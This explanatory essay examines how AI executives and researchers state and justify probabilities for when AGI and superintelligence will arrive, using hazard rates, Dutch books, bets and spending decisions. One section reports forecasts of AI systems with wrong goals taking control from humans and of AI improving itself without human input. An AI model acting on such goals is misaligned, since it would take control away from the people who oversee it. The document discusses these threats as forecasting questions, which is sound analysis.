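# How AI leaders form and justify probabilities for when superintelligence will arrive

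## Who forecasts advanced AI, and what they are forecasting

An AI timeline is a person's view of when artificial intelligence will reach some stated milestone. The most useful timelines give a probability for each date, but public ones are more often a single year or a phrase such as "in two to three years". The two most discussed milestones are artificial general intelligence (AGI), which loosely means AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence, which means AI that is better than the best human experts at nearly all of them. Speakers define both terms differently, sometimes enough to move a date by ten years.

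The best-known forecasters run or helped found the companies that build advanced AI: Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Jack Clark of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk of xAI. Other forecasters study the question as researchers, including Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a small group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind, a frequent critic of the shortest timelines. Forecasts also come from standing panels, such as the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which asks a large group of experts the same written questions and publishes the spread of their answers.

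By early December 2026 the most prominent individual forecasts stood as follows.

| Speaker | Date of statement | Event named | Number or date given |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sam Altman | February 2026 | "Early" superintelligence | By 2028 |
| Sam Altman | December 6, 2026 | The singularity | Humanity is "on the eve" of it; no date |
| Greg Brockman | September 3, 2026 | AGI | Already here, in his personal view |
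| Elon Musk | August 31, 2026 | AI that does anything digital at a superhuman level | By the end of 2027 |
| Elon Musk | September 2026 | AI ahead of people in every field | By the end of 2027 or 2028 |
| Dario Amodei | Press summary, October 2026 | A turning point for AGI | Between 2026 and 2027 |
| Demis Hassabis | October 2026 | AGI, including original thought | In two to three years |
| Geoffrey Hinton, neural network pioneer | September 24, 2026 | Superintelligence | Perhaps another five to ten years |
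| Shane Legg | Late 2025 | "Minimal" AGI | 50% by 2028 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | November 2026 | AI more competent than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Ege Erdil | November 2026 | AI more competent than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Ege Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | Median date of 2040 |

### Probabilities, dates and declarations

Only Legg, Kokotajlo and Erdil attach probabilities to their dates. (A median date counts, because it means the forecaster sees a 50% chance of the event happening by then.) The others give a year or a range of years, or say that advanced AI has already arrived. Listeners can't infer a probability from a range. Hassabis, for example, might think AGI is 55% likely to arrive within his "two to three years", or 95% likely.

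Verbal hedges give only a rough idea of how likely a speaker thinks a forecast is. Altman told a summit in New Delhi that early superintelligence could emerge by 2028, adding, "We could be wrong, but it bears serious consideration" (Deepali, 2026, *Sam Altman says early superintelligence could arrive by 2028*). In a late 2025 interview with the German newspaper Die Welt, quoted by Fortune, he said he would be "very surprised" if extraordinarily capable models, able to do things people cannot, had not appeared by 2030. That sounds like a probability of 90% or more, but the figure is the listener's guess. When asked on a livestream when AGI would happen, Altman called the term "hugely overloaded" and instead gave a company goal of building a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*. That date doesn't imply a probability, because a company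 can sincerely hold a goal that it thinks it will probably miss.

Altman's more recent remarks are vaguer than the February statement, which is still the one to use as his forecast. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), an essay on his blog, he had already written that "the takeoff has started" and that humanity was close to building digital superintelligence. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that in July 2026 he said the singularity, a hypothetical point at which AI advances too fast for people to follow or control, had arrived. At the start of December he told an audience that OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe, but gave no date (Deccan Chronicle, *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'*, 2026). Then, on a podcast released on December 6, he put humanity "on the eve of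 the singularity". Taken literally, this contradicts his July remark, but probably neither was meant literally. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) notes that the singularity has no agreed measurable threshold, so no observation could show either remark to be wrong.

The December podcast also shows how easily an estimate of danger can be mistaken for an estimate of timing. Altman said his confidence that "nothing goes wrong for people" after a full turn to recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems improve AI systems without human input, was "not super-high". This is at least a rough probability estimate, but it concerns how safe RSI would be, not when it would start.

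Musk is more definite. On August 31 he posted that by the end of 2027 AI would have superhuman ability at "anything digital", meaning any task that does not involve moving or making physical things. About three weeks later, in a reply to the AI researcher François Chollet that Mehta (2026) covers in *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028*, he said AI could outperform people in all fields by the end of 2027 or 2028. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus compares the August post with Musk's guess in April 2024 that AI smarter than any one human would arrive around the end of 2025, and concludes that Musk moved the date back two years. This conclusion is a little hasty because the two forecasts describe different events. An AI could beat the smartest person overall and still be clumsy at some digital tasks. Musk also said in 2024 that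 total AI computation would exceed that of all humans in five years, or 2029. In July 2026 he told The Economist that AI would exceed the whole intelligence of humanity in roughly five years, or about 2031, as the Hungarian newspaper Népszava reports in *Elon Musk* (2026). These two forecasts are easier to compare because they describe nearly the same event, and the predicted date moved back by about two years.

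The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI quoted Brockman as saying, at the launch of OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, that humanity had already entered the AGI era, in an article on Hassabis's change of mind about AGI (程, 2026, *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*). Accounts from the briefing support most of this. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that Brockman personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI, though he left users to decide whether Astra fits the definition. He also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, as it once had in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, and described it as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), who quotes the exchange in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, takes it as proof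 that AGI has become a marketing term. Brockman's remarks support a narrower conclusion, that he expressed a personal belief without committing the company to it or naming a test that Astra had passed.

Altman estimated in August that OpenAI would declare AGI achieved internally by December 2026. Latent Space's *OpenAI to reach AGI bar by end-2026* (2026) reports the estimate, which comes from TIME's interviews with the company's leaders for Heath's *Inside OpenAI's Reboot* (2026). The forecast is unusual because Altman's own company decides whether it comes true.

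### What the events are

Legg distinguishes two levels of AGI. Minimal AGI is an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Full AGI spans the whole range of human cognition, including exceptional feats such as developing a new scientific theory or composing a symphony. Superintelligence lies beyond both. To test for minimal AGI, Legg proposes that a system must pass a comprehensive suite of typical human cognitive tasks, after which teams of people with full access to every detail of the system must search for months without finding a weak point. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports that he gives minimal AGI a 50 percent chance by 2028 and puts full AGI three to six years after it, which would be around 2031 to 2034 if minimal AGI arrives in 2028.

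Hassabis has a stricter idea of what the "general" in AGI means. In his view, high scores on fixed benchmarks show only that a system performs well on narrow tasks, and real AGI must have the full cognitive range of the human brain, above all original thought. In February 2026 he proposed what people now call the Einstein test. An AI qualifies as AGI if, given only the scientific knowledge humanity had before 1901, it can derive without hints what Einstein published in 1905 (special relativity, the photoelectric effect, Brownian motion, and the equivalence of mass and energy). His estimate of when AGI will arrive has shortened quickly. For a long time he said it was at least five to ten years away. Early in 2026 he said three to five years, and in an autumn interview with the Wall Street Journal, which 程 summarizes, he said two to three.

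Of the two DeepMind founders, Hassabis expects a comparable level of AI some years sooner than Legg does, unless Legg has shortened his estimate since he gave it. Their dates look similar because Legg says 2028 and Hassabis says, in effect, late 2028 or 2029. But Legg's 2028 is for minimal AGI, which a system could reach without having an original idea. The level on Legg's scale that resembles Hassabis's Einstein test is full AGI, which Legg expects in the early 2030s. Hassabis and Brockman, by contrast, may disagree less than their statements suggest. Brockman said in September that AGI had arrived and Hassabis said in October that it was years away, but they could still agree about what GPT-6 Astra can do. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, took both positions in one podcast. Asked how many years remained until AGI, he said he thought it was here now, then said there was zero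 chance that thousands of AI agents could build a company like Nvidia by themselves.

Amodei mostly avoids the term "AGI". His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes "powerful AI" as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to use a computer as a remote worker would and to carry out tasks lasting days or weeks without supervision. It has no body, but it can direct laboratory equipment or robots through a computer. His description also includes millions of copies, each working many times faster than a person, which he sums up as a "country of geniuses in a data center". A system this capable would not meet his description if a company could afford to run only a few hundred copies. When a press round-up gives Amodei's date for "AGI", as 程 does in one line, it applies his forecast for powerful AI to a milestone that others have defined differently.

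Some forecasts are only about AI's total intellectual capacity. Altman told the New Delhi summit that by the end of 2028, more of the world's intellectual capacity may be inside data centers than outside them, and Musk's five-year forecast compares all AI with all of humanity. With enough chips, AI's total capacity can exceed humanity's even if no single system beats the best human experts. It can also take years to exceed humanity's after the first system beats those experts, if chips are scarce.

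The AI Futures Project uses narrower definitions, ordered by capability. The lowest milestone is the Automated Coder, which fully automates coding. A higher milestone is the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) define a company as having reached SAR when it would rather rely only on automated researchers than employ the best human researchers in the world with no AI. Because the comparison is with people working without AI, a SAR could arrive while people and AI together still did better than AI alone. The definition covers only AI research, so a SAR might be very bad at other work, such as law.

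The next level is Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The AI Futures Project also describes it as AI that can automate all white-collar work. The project's wording varies slightly, with "at least as good as" top experts in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and "better than" in the November post. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) reserves the word superintelligence for the highest level, AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Many others would already call a TED-AI superintelligent.

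The same forecaster gives different dates for different rungs. In Lifland and colleagues' November post, the whole team thinks a SAR will probably arrive in 2027, but its members give TED-AI only a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Readers who see "superintelligence in 2027" in a headline need to know which rung the forecaster meant.

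Large surveys of AI researchers use another event, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which means machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Requiring "every task" and requiring "more cheaply" both tend to make the date later. A TED-AI that could outthink any engineer but not repair a boiler would not count as HLMI, nor would one that cost more than the engineer's salary to run.

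### From the laboratory to the loss of control

These definitions all describe what a system can do, but not whether anyone outside the company can use it, how it affects the economy, or who ends up in charge. Mowshowitz lists several periods that people conflate when they say "timelines": the time until some AI has a given capability, until AI has taken over AI research without human involvement, until effects appear in the physical world, until human decisions can no longer change the outcome, until AIs are visibly in charge, and until everybody is dead.

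Companies usually start selling a new capability soon after they develop it, but not immediately. OpenAI held back GPT-6 Astra for extra safety testing after finding that its hacking abilities might cross the company's "critical" threshold. It then released the model first to a limited set of organizations and kept the strongest of those abilities for a small group of trusted testers, Axios reported. A forecast about what exists inside a laboratory can therefore come true some time before the public can check it. This matters especially for SAR, because a company with automated researchers could use them for its own work and would not need to sell them.

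Economic effects can lag much further behind. When GPT-4 appeared in 2023, Altman thought AI would quickly reshuffle the software industry. Three years later, in an interview summarized by the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网, *Sam Altman最新访谈*, 2026), he said he had underestimated the inertia of the economy and of people. Companies' purchasing, internal processes and employees' habits change more slowly than the models. Altman said that even with OpenAI's coding agent Codex at hand, he still clicks through his email, copies and pastes, and keeps a to-do list by hand, as he has for twenty years. The interview is fair evidence that a person can be roughly right about capabilities and far off about their economic effects. It is weaker evidence about superintelligence, because much of the inertia Altman describes comes from people having to learn to work with a tool, and a system that could do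 the whole job would need less of their cooperation.

Loss of human control is a separate event from AI becoming capable or spreading through the economy. It could come before the economic spread, although people usually picture it coming last, if at all. On Mowshowitz's list, the point of no return could come before most people notice any physical effect. He reports that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, sees a potential AI takeover within six to twelve months. This is a forecast about control, so it would be a mistake to record it as "Christiano expects AGI in 2027". People confuse loss of control with extinction just as often. Introducing a conversation between Kokotajlo and Erdil, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said Kokotajlo believed that AI is likely to kill everyone within the next few years. Kokotajlo replied that he does not think everyone will probably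 be dead in a couple of years. He thinks humans will probably lose control to AIs with the wrong goals unless AI companies slow down substantially.

Readers can easily miss the "unless" in that sentence. Lifland and colleagues likewise assume no substantial deliberate slowdown in their date for SAR. Other speakers leave the matter open. Altman said in December that there would have to be limits on how fast and how far self-improvement may go. If governments imposed such limits, a forecast that assumed none could not be tested, whereas a forecast of what will actually happen, slowdowns included, could turn out wrong. Someone who thinks AI could reach a milestone in 2027 but also thinks governments will step in may honestly give a different date for each kind of forecast.

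### Erdil's two numbers

Erdil's forecasts are a good test of these distinctions because they seem at first to contradict each other. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), he gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029. Yet his median date for full automation is 2040.

Even if the two phrases name the same event, the forecasts are consistent, because the probability that it has happened can rise from 20% by the end of 2028 to 50% by 2040. That implies a chance of about 10% a year for the roughly two years until the end of 2028 and then, if the event has not happened, about 4% a year for the following eleven.

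Erdil expects the chance to fall as the technology improves because the near-term risk comes mostly from what he calls a software-only singularity. In this scenario, better AIs find ways to use a fixed stock of chips and data more efficiently, which yields still better AIs. The loop continues through many orders of magnitude of improvement before it stops, compressing perhaps ten years of progress into six months. He gives this a 10% to 20% chance of happening over the next three years. If AI is already close to doing the research, such a loop should start soon or not at all. Several years without one would therefore be evidence that it does not work, leaving the slower route through more chips, more data and better robots.

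Full automation and expert-beating AI are probably not the same event, however. Patel mentions the 2040 median alongside Erdil's expectation that by next year AI will control robots that do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed, so "full automation" most likely includes physical work. AI cannot automate every job without being able to do what experts do, so full automation cannot come before expert-beating AI, but it can come long after. The probability of full automation by any given date therefore cannot be higher than the probability of expert-beating AI by that date. Erdil's 20% for expert-beating AI before 2029 is consistent with his 2040 median for full automation.

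People with nearly identical beliefs can give very different dates for advanced AI. One reason is that they may be dating different events. Two forecasters might both expect a laboratory to build AI that outperforms experts in 2029 and robots to take over the last physical jobs in 2039. If asked when AI will overtake humans, one might answer 2029, meaning the first event, while the other answers 2039, meaning the second.

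Medians can be this far apart even when forecasters are predicting the same event. Suppose two forecasters agree that expert-beating AI will arrive either through a fast feedback loop in 2027 or 2028, or by a slow route between 2037 and 2056, with every month inside each window equally likely. One gives the fast route 55% and the other gives it 45%. The first forecaster's cumulative probability reaches 50%, the median, in late October 2028. The second's reaches 45% by the end of 2028, stays there until 2037, and reaches 50% in late October 2038. Their medians are ten years apart because they disagree by ten percentage points about the fast route, a difference neither could defend with much confidence.

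Kokotajlo and Erdil are further apart than this. Their probabilities that AI will beat every expert before 2029 differ by thirty percentage points or more. Patel, who had expected a debate, reports that both still consider the difference not huge, and agree that the world needs a plan whether the probability is 20% or 50%.

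## What a probability for an arrival date means

Philosophers and statisticians usually read probabilities like Kokotajlo's 50% and Erdil's 20% as credences, or degrees of belief between 0 and 1. The numbers can't be frequencies, because whether expert-beating AI arrives before 2029 is a one-time event with no repeated trials to count. Philosophers and statisticians usually explain what a degree of belief means in terms of bets.

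The idea goes back to the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey in the 1920s and the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti in the 1930s. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if AGI arrives by the end of 2028 and nothing otherwise. Someone with a credence of 30% thinks 30 cents is a fair price, so she would buy the ticket for 25 cents or sell it for 35. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains that de Finetti identified the credence with this price, taken as a fraction of the prize. Bookmakers' odds are another way to express it. If the fair price is 20 cents, the buyer risks 20 cents to win 80, so the odds are 4 to 1.

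Treating credences as prices gives a reason why they should obey the rules of probability. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, a 40% chance of arriving during 2028, and a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2028. Each number looks reasonable on its own, but together they let a bookie guarantee her a loss, using tickets that pay $1 if AGI arrives in a given period. The bookie sells her a ticket on the period up to the end of 2027 for 30 cents and a ticket on 2028 for 40 cents, then buys from her a ticket covering the whole period for 60 cents. She has paid 70 cents and received 60. If AGI arrives by the end of 2028, she collects $1 on one of her tickets and pays out $1 on the one she sold. If it doesn't, no ticket pays, so she loses 10 cents either way. Such a set of bets is called a Dutch book, and a theorem shows that a bookie can build one against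 anyone whose prices break the probability axioms.

But she could refuse to bet, or a bookie could mistakenly take the wrong side of all three trades and give her a sure 10 cents. Fear of losing money is therefore a poor reason to have consistent credences. A better reason, close to what Ramsey and de Finetti had in mind, is that her prices contradict each other. She values the same prospect at 60 cents or 70 cents depending on how the bets are presented.

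### Betting on superintelligence

A bet on an election works because the winner can collect the money and spend it. Neither is certain after superintelligence arrives. The loser may be dead, or the banks and courts needed to make him pay may no longer work. Even if he pays, the money may be of little use to the winner, because everybody is now rich or because she wanted it to influence how AI turned out and it is too late to do so.

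In *How can I bet on short timelines*, an early post on the forum LessWrong, Kokotajlo gave about a 50% chance that the point of no return would come by 2030. He wrote that money had value to him only before that point, so a bet that paid him afterwards was worth approximately nothing to him, whatever the odds.

The obvious fix is to pay the pessimist first. The economist Garett Jones, on Econlib (2012), called this an "uninsurance policy". Someone who expects US government bonds to be worthless in twelve years takes $1 today from someone who doesn't. He keeps it if he is right, and if he is wrong he pays back perhaps $2 with collateral or $4 without it. Jones thought the hard part was convincing the other side that the pessimist would repay.

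Another economist, Bryan Caplan (2017), made such a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI. Caplan paid $100 upfront, and Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if unaligned AI has not ended the world before January 1, 2030. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026), Caplan reports a second bet on the same terms with Greg Colburn, who received $250 and will owe $500 if he loses.

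Credences are hard to infer from these bets because each man's break-even probability depends partly on what else he could do with the money. Without interest, Yudkowsky expects to come out ahead if he thinks the world is more than 50% likely to end by 2030. But $100 invested for thirteen years at 2% above inflation grows to about $129, which lowers his break-even probability to about 35%. Colburn has the money for less than four years, so his is about 46% at the same interest rate.

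Kokotajlo's more basic objection was that he could borrow money more cheaply than he could get it in advance from a skeptic. When a commenter suggested taking $100 now and returning $1,000 in 2035, he replied that he had already made a deal of this kind, but that a low-interest loan would have cost him about $130. Another commenter, Andy Jones, pointed out that banks lend people little more than the value of their collateral, so borrowing doesn't let anyone bet very much either. In a later post, *Is this a good way to bet on short timelines*, Kokotajlo suggested a bet that wouldn't be repaid in money. He would pay someone now, and if they later came to share his view, they would publicly admit that he had been right and give him a platform. This bet can at least settle while the winnings are still useful, since people can change their minds before the event.

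Caplan's bets also concern extinction, not arrival. Someone sure that a friendly superintelligence would arrive in 2028 ought to take Caplan's side.

For timelines, it is probably more useful to bet on something that should happen on the way to superintelligence, as *You can't really bet on doom* recommends. The best recent example is *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (August 2026), in which the philosopher William MacAskill and two others bet $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and one other. MacAskill's side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, inflation-adjusted US output per person is at least 15% above the highest level it had reached a year or more earlier, so a rebound from a recession would not count. Nobody has put money in escrow, so the bet relies on the parties' reputations.

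The document gives the implied probability as 20%, because the odds are 4 to 1. If both sides care only about the money, MacAskill's side should put the chance at 20% or more and Moll's at 20% or less, so the figure is a limit on their credences rather than anyone's actual credence. Money may also be worth less if MacAskill wins. If explosive growth halved the value of a dollar to him, he would need a credence of at least one in three to find the bet attractive. The parties index the payments to consumer prices, which protects against inflation but not against a dollar mattering less when everyone is rich. As a partial remedy, if MacAskill wins, Moll will send the $40,000 to a charity working on AI safety or similar risks, which may have more use for it then than MacAskill would.

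Even a perfect price for this bet would not give the probability of superintelligence, because AI could beat every expert in 2031 and still take more than two years to raise output by 15%.

### The shape of a timeline

A bet on a single date captures one point on a timeline. The whole timeline is a distribution, with some probability for each year and perhaps some for "never". People who quote one date are summarizing that distribution, for example by its median, mode or mean. The median is the 50% point, which Erdil quotes for full automation. The mode is the most likely year. The mean is the average of the possible dates, weighted by their probability.

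Clark's numbers in *Automating AI Research* show how much the choice matters. He gives about a 60% chance that, by the end of 2028, a frontier model will be able to train its own successor with no human involved. That event is closer to the Superhuman AI Researcher than to superintelligence. He did not expect it in 2026, and he writes that if pressed for a 2027 figure, he would say 30%. His estimates therefore imply roughly a 30% chance by the end of 2027, another 30% in 2028, and 40% later.

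Clark's mode is a tie between 2027 and 2028. If the probability is spread evenly within each year, his median falls around the end of August 2028. The mean depends on how he would distribute the remaining 40%, which he doesn't say. If it were spread evenly over the twenty years from 2029 to 2048, the mean would fall in the spring of 2032, nearly four years after the median. If he gave even 1% to "never", there would be no finite mean, which is a good reason for forecasters to quote medians.

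None of these summaries shows how the forecast should change if 2027 passes without the event. That requires the hazard rate, the probability that the event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. In 2026, Clark gives 2027 and 2028 the same probability, 30% each, and his hazard rate for 2027 is also 30%. If 2027 passes without the event, 70% of his original probability remains, and 30 points of that belong to 2028. His hazard rate for 2028 should therefore be 30/70, or about 43%.

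Clark writes that if the event has not come by the end of 2028, "some fundamental deficiency" in the current paradigm will have become apparent, and people will have to invent something new. His hazard rate should therefore fall sharply in 2029. The table compares the results if the rate stays at 43% and if it drops to 5%, a figure chosen only for illustration.

| By the end of | Hazard rate stays at 43% | Hazard rate drops to 5% |
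| --- | --- | --- |
| 2028 | 60% | 60% |
| 2029 | 77% | 62% |
| 2030 | 87% | 64% |
| 2033 | 98% | 69% |
| 2038 | Over 99% | 76% |

Both columns have the same median and fit every number Clark gives. Only his remark about a deficiency is a reason to prefer the right-hand column. A reader who saw "60% by 2028" and assumed near certainty by 2033 would badly misunderstand his view.

The remark also implies how Clark should update if 2027 is uneventful. Suppose he means it strictly: either current methods are good enough and the event happens by the end of 2028 (60%), or they are deficient (40%). An uneventful 2027 would eliminate 30 of the 100 percentage points. Of the remaining 70, 40 belong to a deficiency, so his credence in one should rise from 40% to 57%. His probability that the event happens in 2028 should also rise, from 30% to 43%, because the other 30 points belong to that year.

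In Patel's February 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei was 90% confident that a "country of geniuses in a data center" would arrive within ten years. He also had a hunch, "more like a 50/50 thing", that it would take one to three years. A 50% chance within three years implies a hazard rate (the chance of arrival in a given year if it hasn't happened yet) of about 21% a year. Going from 50% to 90% over the following seven years implies about the same rate. So on these figures, three years without arrival would hardly lower the chance he gives to each following year. Later in the interview he gave the ten-year figure as "99%, 95%", and either number implies a higher hazard rate after the third year.

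Clark and Amodei each give a probability of 50% or more to a momentous event by about the end of 2028, but they differ on what to expect if it hasn't happened by then. Clark expects a possibly long wait for a new idea, while Amodei still expects the event he predicts fairly soon. Their exact figures shouldn't be compared too closely, because they are predicting different events and Amodei was speaking off the cuff.

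### How a credence should move

Clark's credence in the event by the end of 2028 ought to change a good deal during 2027. It should rise to 100% if the event happens that year and fall to 43% if it doesn't, assuming he learns nothing else. He gives the first outcome a 30% chance and the second a 70% chance, so the weighted average is 0.3 × 100% + 0.7 × 43%, which is 60%, the same as his starting credence.

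A forecaster's probability today must equal the average of the probabilities she might hold later, weighted by how likely she is to hold each one. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI by 2030 a 50% chance and is waiting for a new model next month. She thinks there is a 40% chance that the model will impress her and raise her probability to 65%. She must then be willing to drop to 40% if it disappoints her, because 0.4 × 65% + 0.6 × 40% = 50%. If she would instead stay at 50% after a disappointing model, her expected probability next month is 56%, so she should say 56% today.

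A forecaster's probability should not drift predictably in one direction. If someone gives 30% for 2030 but is sure they will give a higher number next year, 30% is already too low. Large changes, or several in a row in the same direction, can still be reasonable. Hassabis has shortened his estimate more than once, and each change may have been a fair response to news he could not have foreseen. He would be at fault only if he could have predicted the later changes, though a long run of revisions in the same direction is a reason to suspect that he could.

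The rule covers the probability of a fixed claim, but people often misapply it to median dates. A forecaster with a constant hazard rate of 10% a year always has a median about six and a half years away. Each year without the event makes her median date a year later, and she can predict that this will continue for as long as nothing happens. This is not a mistake, because each year there was also a 10% chance that the event would happen and end the forecasting. On its own, the two-year slip in Musk's date for AI exceeding the whole of humanity is what we would expect from someone with a constant hazard rate, but he gave no probability, so he doesn't get much credit for it.

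Philosophers call a stronger form of this rule Reflection, and they disagree about how binding it is. Suppose a researcher is about to join an AI company and expects that a year of lunches with enthusiastic colleagues will take her from 30% to 60%, whatever the evidence shows. She shouldn't move to 60% now, as Reflection would require, but should plan to discount her later estimate. Mahtani argues in *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency* that the Dutch book argument for Reflection fails, even though the Dutch book arguments for the probability axioms succeed. On her account, a person's credences are incoherent only if she would accept as fair a set of bets that loses under every interpretation of the claims involved, much as a logically inconsistent set of sentences is false under every interpretation. That seems right for the researcher, who is predicting a bias and not contradicting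 herself. But when a forecaster expects to change her mind only by learning things and drawing the right conclusions, the averaging rule follows from the axioms, so this exception doesn't apply to her.

### Forecasts that assume nobody slows down

A forecast that assumes no deliberate slowdown, like Lifland and colleagues' date for the Superhuman AI Researcher, is conditional. A bet on it would be void if a deliberate slowdown occurred.

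To turn a conditional forecast into an unconditional one, a reader has to know how likely a slowdown is and what would happen under one. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 50% chance by 2029 without a slowdown and a 10% chance with one, and thinks a slowdown is 30% likely. Her unconditional probability is 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 10%, or 38%. Someone who shared her view of the technology but thought a slowdown was only 10% likely could get 46%.

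A forecast that assumes nobody slows AI down can also mislead in a subtler way. A slowdown is more likely when AI is advancing alarmingly fast, so learning that nobody slowed down is some evidence that there was less to be alarmed about. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that current methods are strong enough to produce expert-beating AI by the end of 2028 unless somebody intervenes. If they are strong enough, she thinks there is a 40% chance that the warning signs will lead governments to step in and prevent it. If they are not, she thinks nobody will intervene.

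Her plain probability of expert-beating AI by the end of 2028 is 30%, which is 60% of 50%. The probability that nobody steps in is 80%, so her probability given that nobody does is 30/80, or 37.5%. But she thinks the probability would be 50% if governments were unable to act. A forecaster who gives a number "assuming no slowdown" usually seems to mean the 50%, a judgment about what the technology can do when left alone, though strictly, a bet that is called off if anyone steps in would be priced at 37.5 cents. The gap between these two numbers grows as forecasters come to expect governments to react to what they see, so it may matter more in 2027 than it did in 2023.

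Amodei's ten-year figure is at least partly unconditional, because it allows for some events that might delay his "country of geniuses". He lists turmoil inside several companies and an invasion of Taiwan that destroys the chip factories. He doesn't mention a deliberate slowdown, so a listener can't tell whether he allowed for one.

### Stated belief and computing power

If bets don't reveal a person's probability well, perhaps actions do. A company head who expects a "country of geniuses" within three years, and trillions of dollars of work for it to do, ought to be buying every chip he can get. Patel put this to Amodei in the February interview and asked how Anthropic could be more cautious than its competitors if Amodei believed what he said.

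Amodei began his answer by explaining that data centers take a year or two to build and reserve, so in early 2026 he had to decide how much computing power Anthropic would have in 2027. The company's revenue had been growing tenfold a year, to about $10 billion, annualized. Two more years of that growth would bring it to $1 trillion by the end of 2027, and he could in theory commit to $1 trillion a year of computing power to match. But if revenue were then only $800 billion, he said, no hedge on earth could save the company from bankruptcy. Growth of fivefold a year, which would still be extraordinary, would bring revenue to only $250 billion.

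Amodei can consistently believe in his 50/50 hunch and still hold back from the huge purchase. Let *p* be the probability that the purchase pays off, *G* the gain if it does, and *L* the loss if it doesn't. The purchase is worth making only if *p* × *G* is larger than (1 − *p*) × *L*, which means that *p* has to be larger than *L* / (*L* + *G*). If ruin counts three times as much as the gain, the threshold is 3/4. At 50%, the purchase would then lose, on average, an amount equal to *G*.

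The factor of three is only an illustration. If ruin counted ten times as much as the gain, Amodei would need to be 91% confident, and if they counted equally, 50% would be enough. Companies differ in how much they would lose by being wrong, so their spending is a poor guide to what their leaders believe. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* (Ma, 2026) compares Anthropic's plan to spend $50 billion on American infrastructure with Amazon's plan to spend $200 billion in 2026 alone. Amazon could get the date wrong by a year and still have its shops and its cloud business, so it could reasonably spend more than Anthropic even if its managers thought AGI was much further off.

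The *p* in this calculation is Amodei's credence that enough revenue will arrive by the time the bills are due, not his credence that the geniuses will arrive. He had high confidence that the technology would come within a few years, but he thought the trillions in revenue might follow one, two or even five years later. A company's lawyers and security team have to approve a new model before the company can use it, and a drug invented by an AI still has to be tested in trials and manufactured. If the technology had a 50% chance of being ready in time and revenue then had a 50% chance of following quickly enough, *p* would be 25%, far below the threshold.

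Patel still objected that the geniuses, if real, could start their own companies or work on improving AI without waiting for a bank or a drug maker to adopt them. He added that even the slow end of Amodei's range seemed to call for about $10 trillion of computing power by 2029. Amodei replied that the industry as a whole was roughly on that path. He said it was building 10 to 15 gigawatts of capacity in 2026 and tripling the amount each year, which would make about 300 gigawatts in 2029, at $10 billion or more per gigawatt per year. When Patel tried to work out Anthropic's share, Amodei said Patel's numbers were too small but wouldn't give the right ones.

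Amodei's caution doesn't show that he is exaggerating, as Patel half suspected, but it doesn't confirm his 50% either, since someone who put the probability at 15% might have bought the same amount. To learn more, one would need to know how much Anthropic has committed for each year and how bad a shortfall would be. Amodei also said he found it hard to see how AI revenue could fail to reach trillions of dollars before 2030, a claim outsiders can check without that information.

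People apply a cruder version of the same test to those who expect a catastrophe. *You can't really bet on doom* retells the psychologist Paul Bloom's story of a computer science professor who gave human extinction within about ten years a 99% chance, but avoided answering when Bloom asked whether he was saving for retirement. Even someone that pessimistic has some reason to save, though less than other people do, because he may be wrong and live to need the pension. Saving also avoids a social cost, which the post treats as the main explanation, since a man who cashes in his pension to enjoy the last days will find it harder to get a minister to listen to him.

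### Is "50%" too precise?

So far we have treated a credence as a single number. Many philosophers think this is a mistake for questions like when superintelligence will arrive. One person might say "50%" about a coin she has tossed thousands of times, while another says it about AGI by 2030 after reading some trend lines, some arguments about what current AI lacks and a few interviews. It seems odd to describe their states of mind in the same way.

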